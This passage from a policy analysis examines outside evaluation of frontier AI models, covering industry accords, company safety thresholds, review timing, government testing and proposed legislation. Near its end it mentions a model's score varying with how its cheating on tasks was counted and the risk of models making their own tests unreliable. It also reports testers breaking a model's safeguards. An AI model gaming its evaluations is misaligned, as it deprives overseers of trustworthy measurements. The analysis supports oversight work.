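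Under the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses only whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could answer yes even if the model's abilities were far more dangerous than the controls were designed for. The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor it likes. The accord's four layers don't require the company to publish the findings.

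The board committee may be the most useful part, because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch. But directors also answer to shareholders, and the public won't know what the auditor told the directors.

### Company thresholds as promises made in advance

The leading developers' policies set capability thresholds at which the company will add safeguards or hold a model back. These thresholds are only a weak form of pre-registration, because the company itself judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite the policy.

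Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The version published in April 2025 also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly says it is doing so. Google DeepMind's framework likewise leaves the decision to company committees, which can consult outside experts if they wish.

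Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives outsiders a more formal role. Anthropic says it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, shares it with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and makes it subject to review by independent external parties. But because the reports come out on a schedule and models are released when they are ready, the review may come long after the decision to release a model. The company also doesn't have to accept the reviewer's view.

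The best-documented dispute over a threshold concerns an earlier version of this policy. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level's protections and said it had ruled out the need for the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy at the time didn't publicly define ASL-4. If that were the whole story, it would be a serious fault, because a company can't convincingly rule out a level it hasn't defined.

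Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of increasingly strict safeguards. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did state which abilities would call for ASL-4. Obsolete acknowledged this but pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to those abilities. The current policy didn't include them.

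Anthropic's reply addresses the most serious version of the charge. It changed the promise in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4 and probably before it had results for that model, so it doesn't seem to have changed its standard in response to a bad result. But it dropped the part most like a registered plan, the warning-sign tests. A threshold describes a worrying ability, and these tests would have specified how to recognise it. Anthropic also updated the policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. It probably had most of its results by then, so any change made that day deserves closer scrutiny than the October one.

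The dispute also shows how hard it is for readers to notice a revision. Anthropic left the removal of the promise out of its main list of changes, but showed it in a marked-up document linked from the same page. The company rejected the suggestion that it could update its commitments at any time, because the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This procedure makes hasty changes harder, but it doesn't give anyone outside Anthropic's governance a say.

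In February 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change. The third version of its policy dropped the earlier unconditional commitment to hold back a model until the required safeguards were ready, and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Still, a stopping rule is worth little as evidence if the company can remove it when it starts to look burdensome.

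California's SB 53 makes quiet revisions harder by requiring a large developer that materially changes its published framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy that remains voluntary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi describes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Anthropic's own summary lists automated research among the thresholds in the voluntary policy but not among the risks in the compliance framework. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic could fairly answer that its voluntary policy goes beyond the law, and that companies would promise less if every promise were enforceable.

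### Outside evidence that arrives after the decision

Even a company that wanted to act on outside evidence would often have received it too late. The table compares the dates for some of the models discussed earlier.

| Model | Release | Outside evidence | Could it have affected the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 22 May 2025 | METR's review of the sabotage report, October 2025 | No |
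| **GPT-5** | 7 August 2025 | METR's report, published the same day | Yes, because OpenAI had earlier access to the findings. The public didn't. |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 5 February 2026 | METR's review of the section on automated research, 8 May 2026 | No |
| **GPT-5.5** | April 2026 | UK AISI's attack on the safeguards, before release | Yes. It led to a fix, which UK AISI couldn't properly check. |
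| **GPT-6 Astra** | September 2026 | Three days of tests by Apollo and four by SecureBio, before release | Yes, if they found a problem quickly |
| **Anthropic's Model 2** | Unreleased in August 2026, but staff were using it heavily | METR's reviews of the Risk Report, October and November 2026 | Not the decision to use it inside the company |

Tests usually come before a release and reviews after it. METR's May review of the Opus 4.6 evidence appeared 92 days after the model's release. A review that late can improve the company's next report, but it can't inform the decision to release the model.

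An outside review can be finished before a launch. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was a short document, and an outsider with a draft could have spotted the problem with the answer options in a day. The company would have had to write its risk argument before the launch instead of on a reporting schedule. That would be inconvenient, but the argument is supposed to influence the launch decision.

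Testing a model just before its public release also comes too late to prevent harm it has already caused. METR traces the focus on release to ordinary consumer products, such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because somebody could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm while working as an agent on the company's own systems.

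METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can take a model off the market or stop its staff using it, but as long as the weights exist, somebody can steal them. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before the model is widely used inside the company, if not earlier. It still considers testing before public release necessary.

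The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased prototype, is the clearest example. Internal models may matter even more now. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI consider their strongest internal models too dangerous to release. If so, the companies are already running their most dangerous models without reaching the stage at which most outside tests take place.

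Existing rules require little outside evidence about the risks of internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of these risks, but no outsider has to check them. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. This gives outsiders at most ten working days, half the time the AEF-1 standard suggests for a typical independent evaluation, and it helps them only if they have access from the first day.

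### Government testers before the 2026 releases

Government testers can get early access to models more easily than most outsiders. In May 2026 the US government's CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Executive Gov (2026), CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. This access is good for measuring dangerous abilities, but CAISI has published few of the results, so readers usually know that it tested a model but not what it concluded.

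An executive order in June went further on access. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that national security agencies will use classified tests to decide which models the order covers, and that developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The government can also share early access with selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers get the model. Taking part is voluntary, no safety test is mandatory, and the developer still controls the release date. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, so early government access wouldn't necessarily reveal whether a model helps with biological weapons or deceives its users.

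Even a strong outside finding can require little of a developer. UK AISI, a British government institute, tested GPT-5.5 in April and found it the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. UK AISI also broke the model's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI released the model after a fix that the institute couldn't properly verify.

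Shakeel Hashim of Transformer argued that this might have been acceptable in 2023 but no longer was, because the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. Hashim objected that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the testers, and that Anthropic or any other developer could have done the same. Hashim didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The fix may have worked, and OpenAI also monitored users and could ban suspicious accounts.

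The criticism is fair, and the remedy would probably have been quick. If the first attack took experts six hours, they could have tried it on the final version within a day or two. Searching for new attacks would have taken longer, but retrying the known one would have replaced a company's assurance with an independent result. Anthropic's Mythos had similar hacking abilities, and Anthropic restricted access to it. The two companies had comparable evidence but made opposite decisions about public access, and the government testers had no formal say in either.

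Government testers also depend on politics. CAISI's renegotiated agreements reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had been about to appoint Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director but dropped the plan while Burns was already joining. The episode suggests that a government evaluator's priorities can change quickly, though it is not evidence about the quality of CAISI's tests.

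### Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. A qualified outsider would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release based on the results. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

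In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) extended this to models that no customer has used. Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarises the main changes. Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. A qualified agency would set levels of model ability that a developer couldn't exceed without adequate safeguards. Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

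OpenAI's leaders published their own essay within hours. They also wanted limits on AI capabilities that companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. But Parekh points out that OpenAI mentioned no government role or enforcement. Without those, a company would presumably decide for itself when it had proved its safeguards well enough, as it does now.

Some bills in Congress would give outside judgment legal force. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An outside test that found a serious weakness but no immediate danger probably wouldn't meet that threshold. Saxena's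 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the states could no longer set a lower threshold. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test its products. They also discussed a procedure for blocking releases, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court (Reuters, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill that Senator Mark Warner supported (Belmore, 2026, *Warner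 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump would still have to sign any bill, and he has said that existing powers are enough.

### Objections to a binding outside judgment

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large developer with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing more easily than a business with many small custom models.

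This is a good objection to a rule that covers everybody. It is weaker against Amodei's June proposal, which applies only above a compute threshold, and against SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hard case is a small company that adapts a powerful model somebody else trained. Exempting the company could let a dangerous change escape testing, but if the law covers it, Sacks is right about the cost. A regulator could require a new test only when the adaptation removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability, though somebody would have to decide when that has happened.

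Amodei's interests are a reason to examine the details of the plan, not to reject outside testing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race between companies makes harm more likely but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race. A rule that slows everyone down may benefit the leader, so it is important that someone other than Anthropic writes the thresholds and licenses the evaluators.

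Sacks has also objected to delay. In August he compared an earlier version of the idea to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences, and predicted that models would wait for tests while China caught up (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He pointed out that aviation and drug regulators can take years to approve a new product. Amodei makes the same complaint about medicine, where he puts the typical approval process at seven to eight years and wants AI to shorten it, so he can't easily dismiss the worry that a safety regulator will become slow. A 30-day limit with a right of appeal would prevent the worst delays, but the law would need a rule on whether the company may release anyway if the limit expires before the tests are finished.

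Whether a queue forms would depend mostly on the number of evaluators. Suppose six developers each release six frontier models a year, and the law requires a test of each model in Amodei's four areas, for a total of 144 tests a year. If each test takes a team 20 working days and a team works 240 days a year, the country would need 12 full-time teams, not counting repeat tests. With six teams, the backlog would grow by 72 tests a year. By May 2026, CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total, and METR was struggling to hire despite having plenty of money.

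Twelve teams is a small number for a wealthy industry, but the evaluators need to be available before lawmakers set a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework for listing obligations, including third-party audits, without stating the prerequisites for the most important ones. Lawmakers could start by requiring outside tests for the few models that show the largest jump in ability, then widen the requirement as more evaluators become available. That would leave some models without an outside test, as now, but would avoid giving companies a reason to rush the evaluators they have.

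Under the White House Accord, by contrast, every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. A sensible argument for this is that the developer knows the model best, and that if an official approves a release, the company may stop looking for problems and later blame the official. But a company can remain responsible without making the final decision. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, remains responsible for its aircraft even though it needs a regulator's certificate. Amodei similarly insists that compliance with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

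Other critics think binding tests wouldn't be enough. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and thezvi doubts that tests and audits will have "teeth" unless the law sets consequences for a bad result. thezvi also worries that a determined company could game a mandatory risk report. A legal veto over releases would give test results consequences, but it would make the choice of test much more contentious, because a company with billions at stake will challenge every doubtful score.

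METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a law had blocked models with time horizons above 40 hours, the release would have depended on the scoring rule. The regulator would need to set that rule before the test and decide what happens if the result is too unreliable to use. It could allow the release, which would favor models that make their own tests unreliable, or block it until someone produces a better measurement, which might take months.
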